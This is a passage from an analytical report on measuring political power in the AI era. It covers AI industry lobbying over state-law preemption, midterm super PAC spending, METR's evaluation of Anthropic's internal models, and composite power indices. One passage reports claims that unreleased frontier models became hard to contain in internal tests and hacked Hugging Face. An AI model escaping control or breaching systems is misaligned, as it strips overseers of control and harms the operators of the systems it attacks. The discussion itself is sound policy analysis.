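Blackburn had unusual leverage because Republican leaders had hardly any votes to spare. The Senate passed the whole bill by 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking a tie. Nashville's music business is tiny compared with the companies that wanted the ban, but it is concentrated in her state. A national table of resources would not have shown that this concentration mattered.

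The size of the industry's defeat depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose the companies wanted a ten-year ban and a researcher scores the result by the ban's length. The companies lost nothing compared with the law before the bill, because there was no ban before or after. They lost five years compared with the compromise and ten compared with the House bill. The House vote was also a sign of power over the agenda, which a study of the Senate vote alone would miss.

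### Losing the vote and trying again

The defeat did not end the campaign for *preemption*, meaning federal rules that override state ones.

| Date | Attempt | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | President signed it |
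| March 2026 | White House framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan draft with a three-year override | Led to a bill that one sponsor wants to make more favourable to states |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement arguing that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws | Proposed, not final |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the executive order, the framework and the FTC statement are not statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws in this way. Still, the executive order brought back, without needing senators' votes, a version of the link to broadband money that they had just rejected. A researcher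 who counted only acts of Congress would miss this and find that the industry had won nothing since the Senate vote.

A dispute in Colorado shows why formal results, such as court judgments, may not be enough to measure political success. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices and, according to EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements. A record of court judgments would show no victory for xAI, even though the law it challenged had been replaced.

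Colorado's legislature had amended the act before and may have wanted a weaker law anyway, so we can't be sure that xAI or the Justice Department caused the change. Applying Nagel's definition of power means estimating what would have happened if xAI had been indifferent to the law. The best available evidence would come from states that passed similar laws and faced no lawsuit. If they weakened their laws just as much, the lawsuits probably made little difference in Colorado.

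Companies can also win concessions before a law takes effect. In December 2025 Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to bring New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, closer to California's SB 53. It described her as having gutted the act. A researcher who recorded only whether the act passed would miss any such concessions and count it as a defeat for companies that wanted no state rules. To measure how much the industry gained, a researcher would have to compare the successive drafts clause by clause and establish who asked for each change, since Hochul may have had her own reasons for wanting the two states' rules to match.

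The federal bill has changed in the other direction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but leave general laws and protections for minors in place. After Democrats won the House in November 2026, Trahan called for the bill to leave in force any state law that is more protective.

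The industry's allies began by seeking a ten-year ban on state AI laws and now have a much narrower bill that may not restrict the strictest states at all, which could mean that their effort has failed. But Congress is still discussing how far to override the states, and a Democrat is co-sponsoring the bill, which could also mean that the effort is still having an effect. Which reading is right depends on what Congress would have discussed if the companies had never asked for a ban.

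### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Elections seem to offer a cleaner test, because the spending is on record and every race has a winner. Most of the AI money went through *super PACs*, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

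Even with complete records, which side should have won depends on whether we count money available or money spent. Leading the Future started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so a count of money available would have put the industry ahead. But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the industry side spent $27.9 million on races, compared with $44.4 million for groups that wanted tighter rules, so a count of money spent would have put its opponents ahead.

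The records are also less complete than they look. Among candidates in competitive general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Published figures for the AI money supporting her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because they cover different groups and periods. None includes "dark money" from non-profits that do not disclose their donors.

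#### A primary with two losers

Both networks spent the most on the same Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second. If power means getting a particular person elected or defeated, Leading the Future won, although Public First spent almost twice as much.

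But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have gained very little on policy for its $8.1 million. The race may still have frightened other state legislators who were thinking of sponsoring a similar bill, or shown them that doing so attracts $15 million in support. One primary result cannot separate these effects. The most important evidence would be the bills that legislators did or did not introduce afterwards.

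#### Money follows likely winners

Super PACs can raise their win rates by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. The clearest figures come from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI groups. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

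A better score subtracts the wins that were likely without the money:

extra wins = actual wins − sum of each candidate's chance of winning beforehand

Suppose the 74 favourites each had a 95% chance of winning and the other 18 candidates each had a 50% chance. The expected number of wins would be 70.3 + 9 = 79.3. White's figures give Fairshake 84 wins, which is 4.7 more. If the favourites' chances were 99%, the difference would be only 1.7 wins. Most of a 92% success rate would then reflect Fairshake's choice of races.

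The odds have to date from before the groups announce their plans, because later odds may already reflect expected spending. Some such records exist. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*, published before the primaries, gave Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, a 44% chance of winning his primary in San Francisco. He won the seat with Public First's support, which is more informative than a win by an incumbent with no serious opponent.

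Money can also go to allies who are at risk of losing. Graham received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) attributes this to an industry desperate to keep its allies in a hostile climate. If so, comparing spending with results would make money look useless or even harmful, just as a drug can look dangerous if doctors give it only to the sickest patients.

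A single race can also determine spending totals. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counted 12 competitive races on the day after the election and found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But about $64 million of the losing money was crypto's spending on the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the groups spent more on winners than on losers, who received less than $11 million of support, though the groups still lost eight of the other 11 races. Both comparisons include crypto money, so neither tests the effect of AI money alone.

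#### The Democratic wave

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage identifies. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only one of them as competitive but agrees that the industry's groups did badly and that groups favouring safety did well. These results might suggest that voters rejected the industry's message, or that Public First spent its money better.

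The results look different when sorted by party. The table covers the races that Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (wants stronger safeguards) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (wants light regulation) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

The candidate's party predicts 12 of these 13 results, whichever network paid. The table counts one Florida race twice because the networks backed opposing candidates there, and it has too few races to rule out some effect of money. But it gives no reason to think that Public First's support helped candidates more than Leading the Future's did. Public First did better mainly because it backed more Democrats in a year when Democrats flipped over 40 House seats.

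Wealthy donors with other interests did badly on the same night. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. This makes it less likely that hostility to AI explains the industry's losses.

The wave is also the main reason the year's best record is hard to interpret. Two groups that campaign against candidates friendly to the AI industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claimed 11 defeats from 11 attempts. One senator was on both lists, so there were ten different targets, nine of them Republicans. If the races were independent and each target had a 50% chance of losing anyway, the probability of all ten losing would be about 0.1%. With a 90% chance each, it would be 35%. But a national wave moves many races in the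 same direction, so these ten defeats are weaker evidence of the groups' influence than ten independent ones would be. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence about public opinion, because voters were not choosing between parties. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. In these votes, the companies behind data centres failed to turn their enormous resources into political results. But measures reach the ballot where opponents have managed to organise, and places that welcomed a data centre did not need a vote. The count therefore does not measure how often companies get permission to build.

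AI's effect on the elections for Congress is harder to determine. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, because a voter who would have chosen the Democrat anyway can honestly call AI a major factor.

#### Which companies count as the industry

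The phrase "AI money" covers funding for opposing political networks. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the network on the other side. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, so the $40 million is not directly comparable with Brockman's donations to a super PAC.

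If the two camps count as one industry, that industry both wins and loses whenever they back opposing candidates, so it appears to have spent heavily for little result. If they count separately, the spending looks more like a contest in which each side limits the other's influence. As with rival AI assistants, they limit each other only where their aims differ, and they share some aims because both developers need permits and electricity for data centres.

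#### What the money was for

The networks' election spending was a means of influencing AI policy. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Supporting a safe incumbent could serve these aims without affecting who wins, because the incumbent may feel grateful or fear losing the group's support. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The general election is therefore a poor test of whether their money can change results, and the 5% figure doesn't show whether the rest of the money bought influence over the winners.

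White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them, and that their defeats have reduced that fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups too. He predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, one requiring testing and approval for the most powerful models, though the President would still have to sign it. If Congress passes such a bill, that will be some evidence that the election reduced the industry's power. But Democrats had already made AI a priority, so the bill could pass because they hold more seats, even if legislators are as afraid of the industry as before.

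Hashim also expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation, so the positions they took before the election are a better guide to what they want.

### A study with the decisions chosen in advance

The cases so far are prominent, like the proposals in Gilens and Page's data, and in most of them the industry lost or could have lost. They suggest that money does not reliably produce the results its owners want when the public is paying attention and the other side is organised.

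A better study would select the decisions it examines before anyone knew their outcomes. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The coming AI backlash*, so researchers could draw 200 bills at random at the start of the next session. They could add random samples of agency rules, government contracts and planning applications. The sample would include decisions that never make the news, but it would still miss bills that lawmakers were afraid to introduce.

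For each decision, the researchers would record what each company, trade association and campaign group wanted, and how much it cared, before the first hearing or vote. They could use dated filings and confidential interviews, and enter "no position" for any group that had none. They would also score each draft on a fixed scale. A bill that began with mandatory audits and ended with a disclosure form would then count as a partial success for companies that opposed it, even if it passed.

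The results need a baseline. Public opinion would predict many defeats for the industry, since the Council on Foreign Relations reports that only 26% of voters feel positive about AI and 46% feel negative. Party control would also predict a good deal. On a Newsweek scale from 1 for sceptics to 5 for enthusiasts, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The researchers would estimate from opinion and party how often each actor should succeed, and compare this with what happened:

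excess success = actual success rate − success rate predicted by public opinion and party control

Suppose an industry group takes a position on all 200 bills. The baseline predicts that it will get its way on 52% of them, and it does so on 60%. Its excess success is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if the bills are independent and the baseline is accurate. With only 50 bills, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same 8-point excess could easily be due to chance. So a handful of famous cases cannot settle the dispute, even if researchers interpret each one correctly.

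The baseline could also remove some of the power that the study is meant to measure. If a company succeeded because it had persuaded the public, researchers would attribute its success to public opinion, as in Kunievsky's model, and they would attribute it to party control if the company's donations had helped one party win a legislature. Researchers could reduce this problem by using polls and election forecasts from before the company's campaign, but the baseline would still include influence that had built up over many years.

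In the last step, the researchers would add each actor's campaign spending, lobbying budget and computing capacity to the model and check whether it predicted new decisions more accurately. If it did, resources would be useful evidence of political power even though their owners sometimes lose. Otherwise, a company's growing share of the world's chips would be a poor warning that it was gaining control over the law. Decisions on which Anthropic and OpenAI's backers wanted different things would be especially valuable because they could show whose resources made the difference.

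## Whether AI creates power that existing measures miss

Even with a perfect sample of decisions, a study would mislead if it left out an actor, started too late or counted the wrong models. Some writers argue that AI makes these mistakes likely, on the grounds that AI systems can hold power, that AI lets people act before there is any decision to study, and that the most capable models may be ones the public has never seen. Sceptics can reply that the older concepts already cover these cases and researchers only lack data.

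### AI systems as holders of power

*The Digital Gorilla* counts some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. It contrasts them with older technologies such as the printing press and electricity, which mainly added to the power of existing actors. AI systems screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement, and their effects are hard to predict or to trace to any one person. The claim is about what these systems do in society and does not require them to be conscious, just as a company can be treated as an actor without having feelings.

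Most measures of power do not count AI systems as actors. Dahl's list of possible actors ran from individuals to nation-states and ended with "other human aggregates". Heitzig and Potham's metric measures only what people can achieve, so an AI system affects the score only by helping or hindering someone.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) takes a position between these two. Lazar is mainly interested in power that people exercise through automated systems, by determining what others may know, what they may have and what their options are. If a welfare office uses software to apply a fixed set of rules, the office has power over claimants and the software is its tool. But Lazar thinks a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control.

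Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. This is debatable even by his own test, because OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain or withdraw them. But employees don't read most of the answers, and Lazar's exception covers systems that work too fast and at too large a scale for their makers to control. A company may control a model's general behaviour but have very little control over any particular answer.

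A concentration score can change greatly depending on who or what is counted as holding the power. Suppose a million people each make one equally important decision, such as choosing an energy supplier, and 600,000 of them leave it to copies of the same model. The table gives the HHI for all million decisions. In the last column, six companies each run a sixth of the copies, as they could with an open-weight model.

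| Who holds the delegated decisions | HHI if one company runs every copy | HHI if six companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Each person who delegated | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each copy of the model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The company running the copies | 3,600 | 600 |
| The model, as a single holder | 3,600 | 3,600 |

Measuring concentration by model instead of by company gives the same score when one company runs every copy, but a score six times as high when six companies run them. The higher score reflects the risk that all the copies could make the same mistake, while the lower score reflects that each of the six companies could correct it.

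Auditors could improve on all four rows by testing what the delegated decisions depend on. They could change the users' instructions, then the company's, and then swap in a rival's model. Suppose 70% of the delegated decisions change only with the users' instructions, 20% change with the company's instructions, and 10% change only with the rival's model. The company then determines 12% of all decisions, the model's own tendencies determine 6%, and individuals still make the other 82%. The HHI falls from 3,600 to 180 (12² + 6²).

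The 12% covers only the instructions that the auditors tried. A company that could retrain its model to favour one supplier might be able to change many more decisions, and ignoring that ability would be what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. The company's share could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 60%, depending partly on whether users would notice and leave.

The 6% is harder to assign to a holder. *The Digital Gorilla* would support counting it as the model's power. Lazar argues that only agents exercise power, so social structures such as norms and incentives shape people's lives without holding it. A tendency that nobody chose, in a model that only answers requests, seems closer to a structure than to an agent. The 6% still belongs in the results because it affects 60,000 people, but an analyst could report it separately without naming a holder.

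The case for counting an AI system as a holder of power is much stronger when nobody can control it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said the companies' most advanced models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A system meets Lazar's test as long as nobody can stop it. A list of holders limited to humans and their organisations would have to attribute the system's power to a company that didn't control it, or to nobody.

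Researchers could add AI systems to the list without redefining power. Dahl's formula still works when A is an AI system, provided they can estimate what would have happened without that system. They would need a rule against double counting, so that a company and a model it fully controls are not both credited with the same 60% of decisions. They would also have to guard against companies blaming their models for choices managers made.

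### Acting before there is a decision

Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes are usually credited with describing three "faces" of power: winning decisions, controlling the agenda and shaping what people want. Tumin and Edelmann argue that AI adds a fourth, *pre-emptive power*, which is forecasting events and acting on the forecast before other people know there is anything to decide. In their account, this power lies in the data, software, staff and rules together, not in the technology alone.

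One example in *AI Power at Tempo* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2026) is the use of Viz.ai at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California. The software looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. When it finds them, it gives the case priority, alerts specialists and triggers a response that staff have prepared in advance. Without the software, a scan might wait its turn until a radiologist read it. By the time a specialist decides on treatment, the software has influenced which patient the specialist is looking at. Tumin and Edelmann present this as a success, and faster treatment is good for patients with strokes.

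So far, this is hard to distinguish from agenda control. Somebody chose how confident the software must be before it sends an alert, and that choice helps determine which cases reach the specialist first. Tumin and Edelmann themselves write that AI systems always reflect earlier choices about design and control. They want leaders to ask who set the thresholds, chose the data and designed the means of overriding the system. Those questions are about people who set the agenda months before the patient arrived.

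A better candidate for a new kind of power is a system that acts on its forecast instead of only ranking cases. Suppose a company's software predicts that the residents of a street will organise against a new data centre, and automatically offers each household a payment before anyone has called a meeting. The company is adjusting to what it expects the residents to do, which reverses Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, in which weaker parties adjust to what they expect a powerful actor to do. The residents haven't held back a complaint out of fear, and the company hasn't changed what they think about data centres.

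Dahl's formula still covers this case. If the payments lower the chance of a protest from 0.6 to 0.1, the formula gives a difference of 0.5. Acting before the residents organise makes the company's power harder to observe, but the company is still changing what other people do. Tumin and Edelmann define the fourth face by its timing, since it operates "before any individual deliberates". That timing helps researchers decide when to start collecting evidence, but it is a weak reason to add a separate kind of power to a measure.

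Prediction systems can also make some of the evidence easier to collect. Crenson had to infer what Gary might have done about its air pollution from what East Chicago did. A system that acts on forecasts can store its estimate of what would have happened, along with the action it took. But acting on a forecast prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. If residents receive payments and no protest takes place, the payments may have prevented one, or the residents may never have planned one.

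Researchers can estimate an AI system's influence by comparing cases just above and just below its threshold for action. Suppose stroke software scores scans from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 70 or above. Patients who score 70 or 71 see a specialist after 20 minutes on average, while those who score 68 or 69 wait 50 minutes. The two groups are nearly identical medically, so the alert probably accounts for most of the 30-minute difference. An auditor would need the scores, the threshold, the waiting times and a record of when staff overrode the system.

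The same records would show who holds the power. If 100 equally large hospitals each set their own threshold, the HHI for those decisions is 100. If they all accept the supplier's default, it could be as high as 10,000, but a list of hospitals wouldn't show the difference. The supplier has less power if hospitals can easily change the default and would do so if it harmed their patients.

A list of customers would also overstate how many organisations have gained this kind of power. *AI Power at Tempo* cites a randomised trial of 515 firms as evidence that the value of AI is limited mainly by managers' ability to find uses for it, rather than by access to it. The failures the paper describes include an algorithm from Optum, a health company, that encoded racial bias. Such harm can occur without anyone wanting it, so evidence that a threshold affects people doesn't show that somebody used it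 to get their way.

### Capability that stays inside the company

Unlike thresholds and alerts, which leave traces in the organisations that use them, a developer's strongest model may leave hardly any trace outside the company. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

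Outsiders sometimes learn of such models from their results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. But the company chose to publish that result, and it would have had less reason to announce a new trading strategy or a plan for winning over legislators.

Sales figures leave out a model that nobody can buy, and usage figures can show a market becoming less concentrated while the leading company's private advantage grows. Suppose five companies have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the world's AI use. The leader moves half the chips that serve its customers to an unreleased model, so its customers use its AI half as much, while use of the other companies' models stays the same. The leader's share falls to 25 percent, which puts it in second place, and the HHI for usage falls from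 2,850 to about 2,580.

Public benchmarks, which compare models on fixed sets of tasks, have a similar problem because they cover only models that companies have released. Suppose two developers start with the same score. One improves its models by one point a month and releases each version a month after finishing it. The other improves by two points a month but holds each version back for six months. After a year, their best internal models have gained 12 and 24 points, but their best public models have gained 11 and 12, so the second developer's 12-point lead appears to be one point.

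Data on a company's internal models can change the conclusions drawn from its public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability had jumped once and the rate of progress had otherwise not changed. Adding data on the internal models rules out that interpretation.

#### What METR could see

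Much of the data on these internal models comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

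This evidence is about Anthropic's speed and doesn't show whether the company gained a lead over its rivals. If OpenAI had accelerated just as much, Anthropic might have gained nothing on it. An evaluator would need comparable data from several companies to tell whether capability was becoming more concentrated.

The public also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

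The wording of public statements can matter as much as the missing data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said AI had made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with both 1.97 and 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

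#### What would reveal a lead

The most direct evidence would be scores for each developer's best internal model on the same tests, dated from when training finished rather than from release. Evaluators could keep the tests secret and publish only how many months each company's internal models were ahead of its public ones. If the figures for three companies were two, three and nine months, readers would learn that the third company had a much larger internal lead than the others, but not how it trained its models.

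Records of how companies use their compute would provide a check. If a developer runs the equivalent of a million H100s and its customers use 400,000 of them, the other 600,000 are available for training, experiments and its own AI workers. A sudden rise in that second number would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove that the developer has a better model. It would also help to know how much of the company's work its internal models do and who can give them orders, because an unreleased model that replaces employees removes people who could have refused to cooperate.

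Anthropic has moved some way towards this kind of access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish some safety-relevant information, such as commercially sensitive details about compute and training, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

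Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgement, and that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Measuring a lead has the same problem, since an auditor cannot compare "significantly faster" at one company with "substantially faster" at another.

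Voluntary access also misses developers that refuse, and the company with the largest hidden lead may have the most reason to do so. Results from three cooperative developers could therefore be seriously misleading about a fourth. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into internal deployments. A country could require both by law from every developer within its borders, but not from their foreign rivals.

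Existing concepts of power cover most of these cases. States have always hidden weapons, and a secret model is part of what Dahl called the base of power, whether or not anyone can count it. Finding the model would not establish how much power its owner has, because the company would still have to turn the model's abilities into results. Existing concepts also cover pre-emptive power, although measuring it takes records that researchers of agenda control rarely had. The exception is AI systems outside anyone's effective control, which would require counting something other than people and their organisations as a holder of power.

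Companies own most of the missing data. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but Anthropic decided which evidence to remove. A company in that position can influence whether its growing lead becomes a public issue, which is the kind of agenda control Bachrach and Baratz described.

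## Combining the measures: one index, separate profiles or expert judgement

Even an evaluator with full access to company records would have many figures, which may conflict. In a single year, chip ownership could become more concentrated while the market for AI models became less so, and lobbyists could lose more often while workers became easier to replace. Policymakers usually want to know whether power is becoming more concentrated overall. To answer them, an analyst can combine the figures into one index, publish them side by side as a profile, or ask experts to judge.

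### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) present the most developed plan for a single index in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They divide the people and organisations involved in AI into four groups: academia, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and government. Because they treat power as a relation, they would rate each group's power over every other group. That makes twelve relations, since companies' power over governments is counted separately from the reverse.

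For each relation between an actor A and an actor B, the index would record six things:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four are Dahl's, with "degree" as another name for the amount of power. For companies and governments, the bases include money and expertise, and the scope includes whether a government passes laws that suit the companies. The cost to A is what it takes to influence B. The paper describes the cost to B both as the cost of complying and as the cost of refusing, so anyone building the index would have to choose between them. For example, accepting an AI company's new terms might cost a ministry little, while rejecting them might be ruinous.

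Kim and colleagues recommend a Delphi process to settle the details. It would start with an open discussion of whether the index is feasible. In later rounds, people from all four groups would propose indicators and data sources, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is especially useful here because the participants have power over one another, and in an open meeting campaigners might defer to engineers and professors.

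So far the index is only a design. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists ten steps for building a composite index, and the paper takes the first, developing a theoretical framework. Later steps include choosing data, filling gaps, setting weights and testing how much the results depend on these choices. As of December 2026, Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published any scores or Delphi results.

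They provisionally judge that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. Their evidence is that hardware has become cheaper, private investment has grown and capable models have become widely available. These are all changes in the bases of power, so the inference risks the vehicle fallacy. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also strengthen universities and campaign groups that could not afford them before.

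The design covers power over others but not people's power to achieve their own goals, and it does not treat AI systems as holders of power. It also focuses on power that actors exercise, which risks the exercise fallacy. Kim and colleagues say the framework could expand to include agenda control and preference shaping.

The choice of groups matters most for measuring concentration. If the technology sector counts as one actor, a single company could absorb all its rivals and leave most of the entries unchanged. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index could split the sector into, for example, ten actors. That would make 13 actors, 156 relations and 936 entries to fill in for every edition. Many of these entries would cover relations on which nobody collects data.

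A related proposal, *Measuring What Matters* (2025), would score AI providers on whether the people they affect can influence the providers' objectives, safeguards and deployment. This comes closer to measuring whether people can contest an arrangement. But a company could improve its score by consulting the public more widely while the public became more dependent on it.

### The case for one number

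Kim and colleagues argue that a single index attracts attention that a long report does not. Their main example is the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education and helped broaden a debate that had focused on economic growth. An index also allows comparison over time, so policymakers can see whether a change followed an intervention. It helps hold powerful actors to account, because people cannot demand a justification for a disparity until somebody has documented it.

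There is some evidence that companies respond to published scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, and developers became more transparent on average after it first appeared. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, since there was no similar group of unrated developers to compare them with. Disclosure is also easier to change than power, because a company can publish a document in a week at little cost but would have to give up something valuable to reduce its score on a good measure of power.

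### Power has no currency

In 1979, the political scientist David Baldwin set out the main objection to a single number in *Power Analysis and World Politics*. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, so money provides a common measure of what the two are worth. Politics has no such measure, because a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for the leadership of a group of poorer countries. Baldwin accepts that some resources, such as money, information and a reputation for credible threats, are useful in more situations than others, but he thinks no political resource is nearly as exchangeable as money is in an economy.

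A resource that gives an actor power in one setting can reduce it in another. In Baldwin's example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. An AI company's skill at breaking into computer systems might win it contracts with a defence ministry but make hospitals reluctant to use its products. An index that added points for this skill would overstate the company's power over hospitals.

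This also suggests a different explanation for the conversion problem. When a rich or heavily armed actor loses, Baldwin suggests that it may have had the wrong resources for that contest, like a player holding a great bridge hand in a game of poker, whereas observers often say that it used good resources badly. For example, money may have failed to save the ban on state AI laws because it was the wrong resource for persuading a senator whose state had a music industry to protect, not necessarily because it was badly spent.

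Baldwin's remedy is to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before counting anything. He answers the possible objection that this would produce millions of separate measures by quoting Harold and Margaret Sprout, two scholars of international relations, who proposed eliminating remote possibilities until only a core of important ones remained. For AI, the core might include whether one company could cut its rivals off from chips, whether a government could stay in office after losing an election, and whether the owner of an assistant could swing a referendum. Compute would matter a lot for the first and very little for the last, as the persuasion experiments suggest.

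Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, agrees that power has no common unit and adds that the value of a resource depends on legitimacy. A police force that the public accepts seldom needs its weapons, so a count of guns could rank it as less powerful than a widely hated one. A count of the AI systems a government uses to monitor its citizens would have the same problem.

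Guzzini also argues that measures of power affect the politics they describe. Calling an actor powerful suggests that it could have acted differently, so people expect it to justify what it does and fails to do. But powerful actors can also use the description to their advantage. Guzzini argues that claims about America's unmatched power in the early 2000s helped justify its interventions abroad and its exemption from rules that applied to other countries.

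If an AI index put one developer far ahead, regulators might examine that developer more closely, or the developer might argue that no rule should pass without its advice. A government that ranked second might spend more to catch up. Companies could also lower their scores without giving up any power. For instance, a company could lower its score for chip ownership by selling its data centres to an investment fund and renting them back on a twenty-year contract.

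The best answer to these objections may come from a 1969 lecture by the political scientist Daniel Frei, which Guzzini discusses. Frei also thought that power had no objective measure, but he hoped that governments might agree on stand-ins for it, so that they would not have to fight to find out who was stronger. An index could be useful in this way even if it measured nothing exactly. The threshold of 1,800 in the American merger guidelines is also a convention, and it works because officials and companies know in advance what will follow from it. A convention for AI would be harder to establish, because companies and governments would already know where they stood on the scale they were arguing about.

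### What the weights decide

Suppose an index rates two companies from 1 to 10 on bases, means and scope. Company A scores 9, 1 and 5, so it is very rich but has almost no way of using its wealth in politics. Company B scores 5, 5 and 5. Both have an arithmetic mean of 5. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, separates them:

A: ∛(9 × 1 × 5) ≈ 3.6

B: ∛(5 × 5 × 5) = 5

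| Way of combining the scores | Company A | Company B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Geometric mean | 3.6 | 5 | B |
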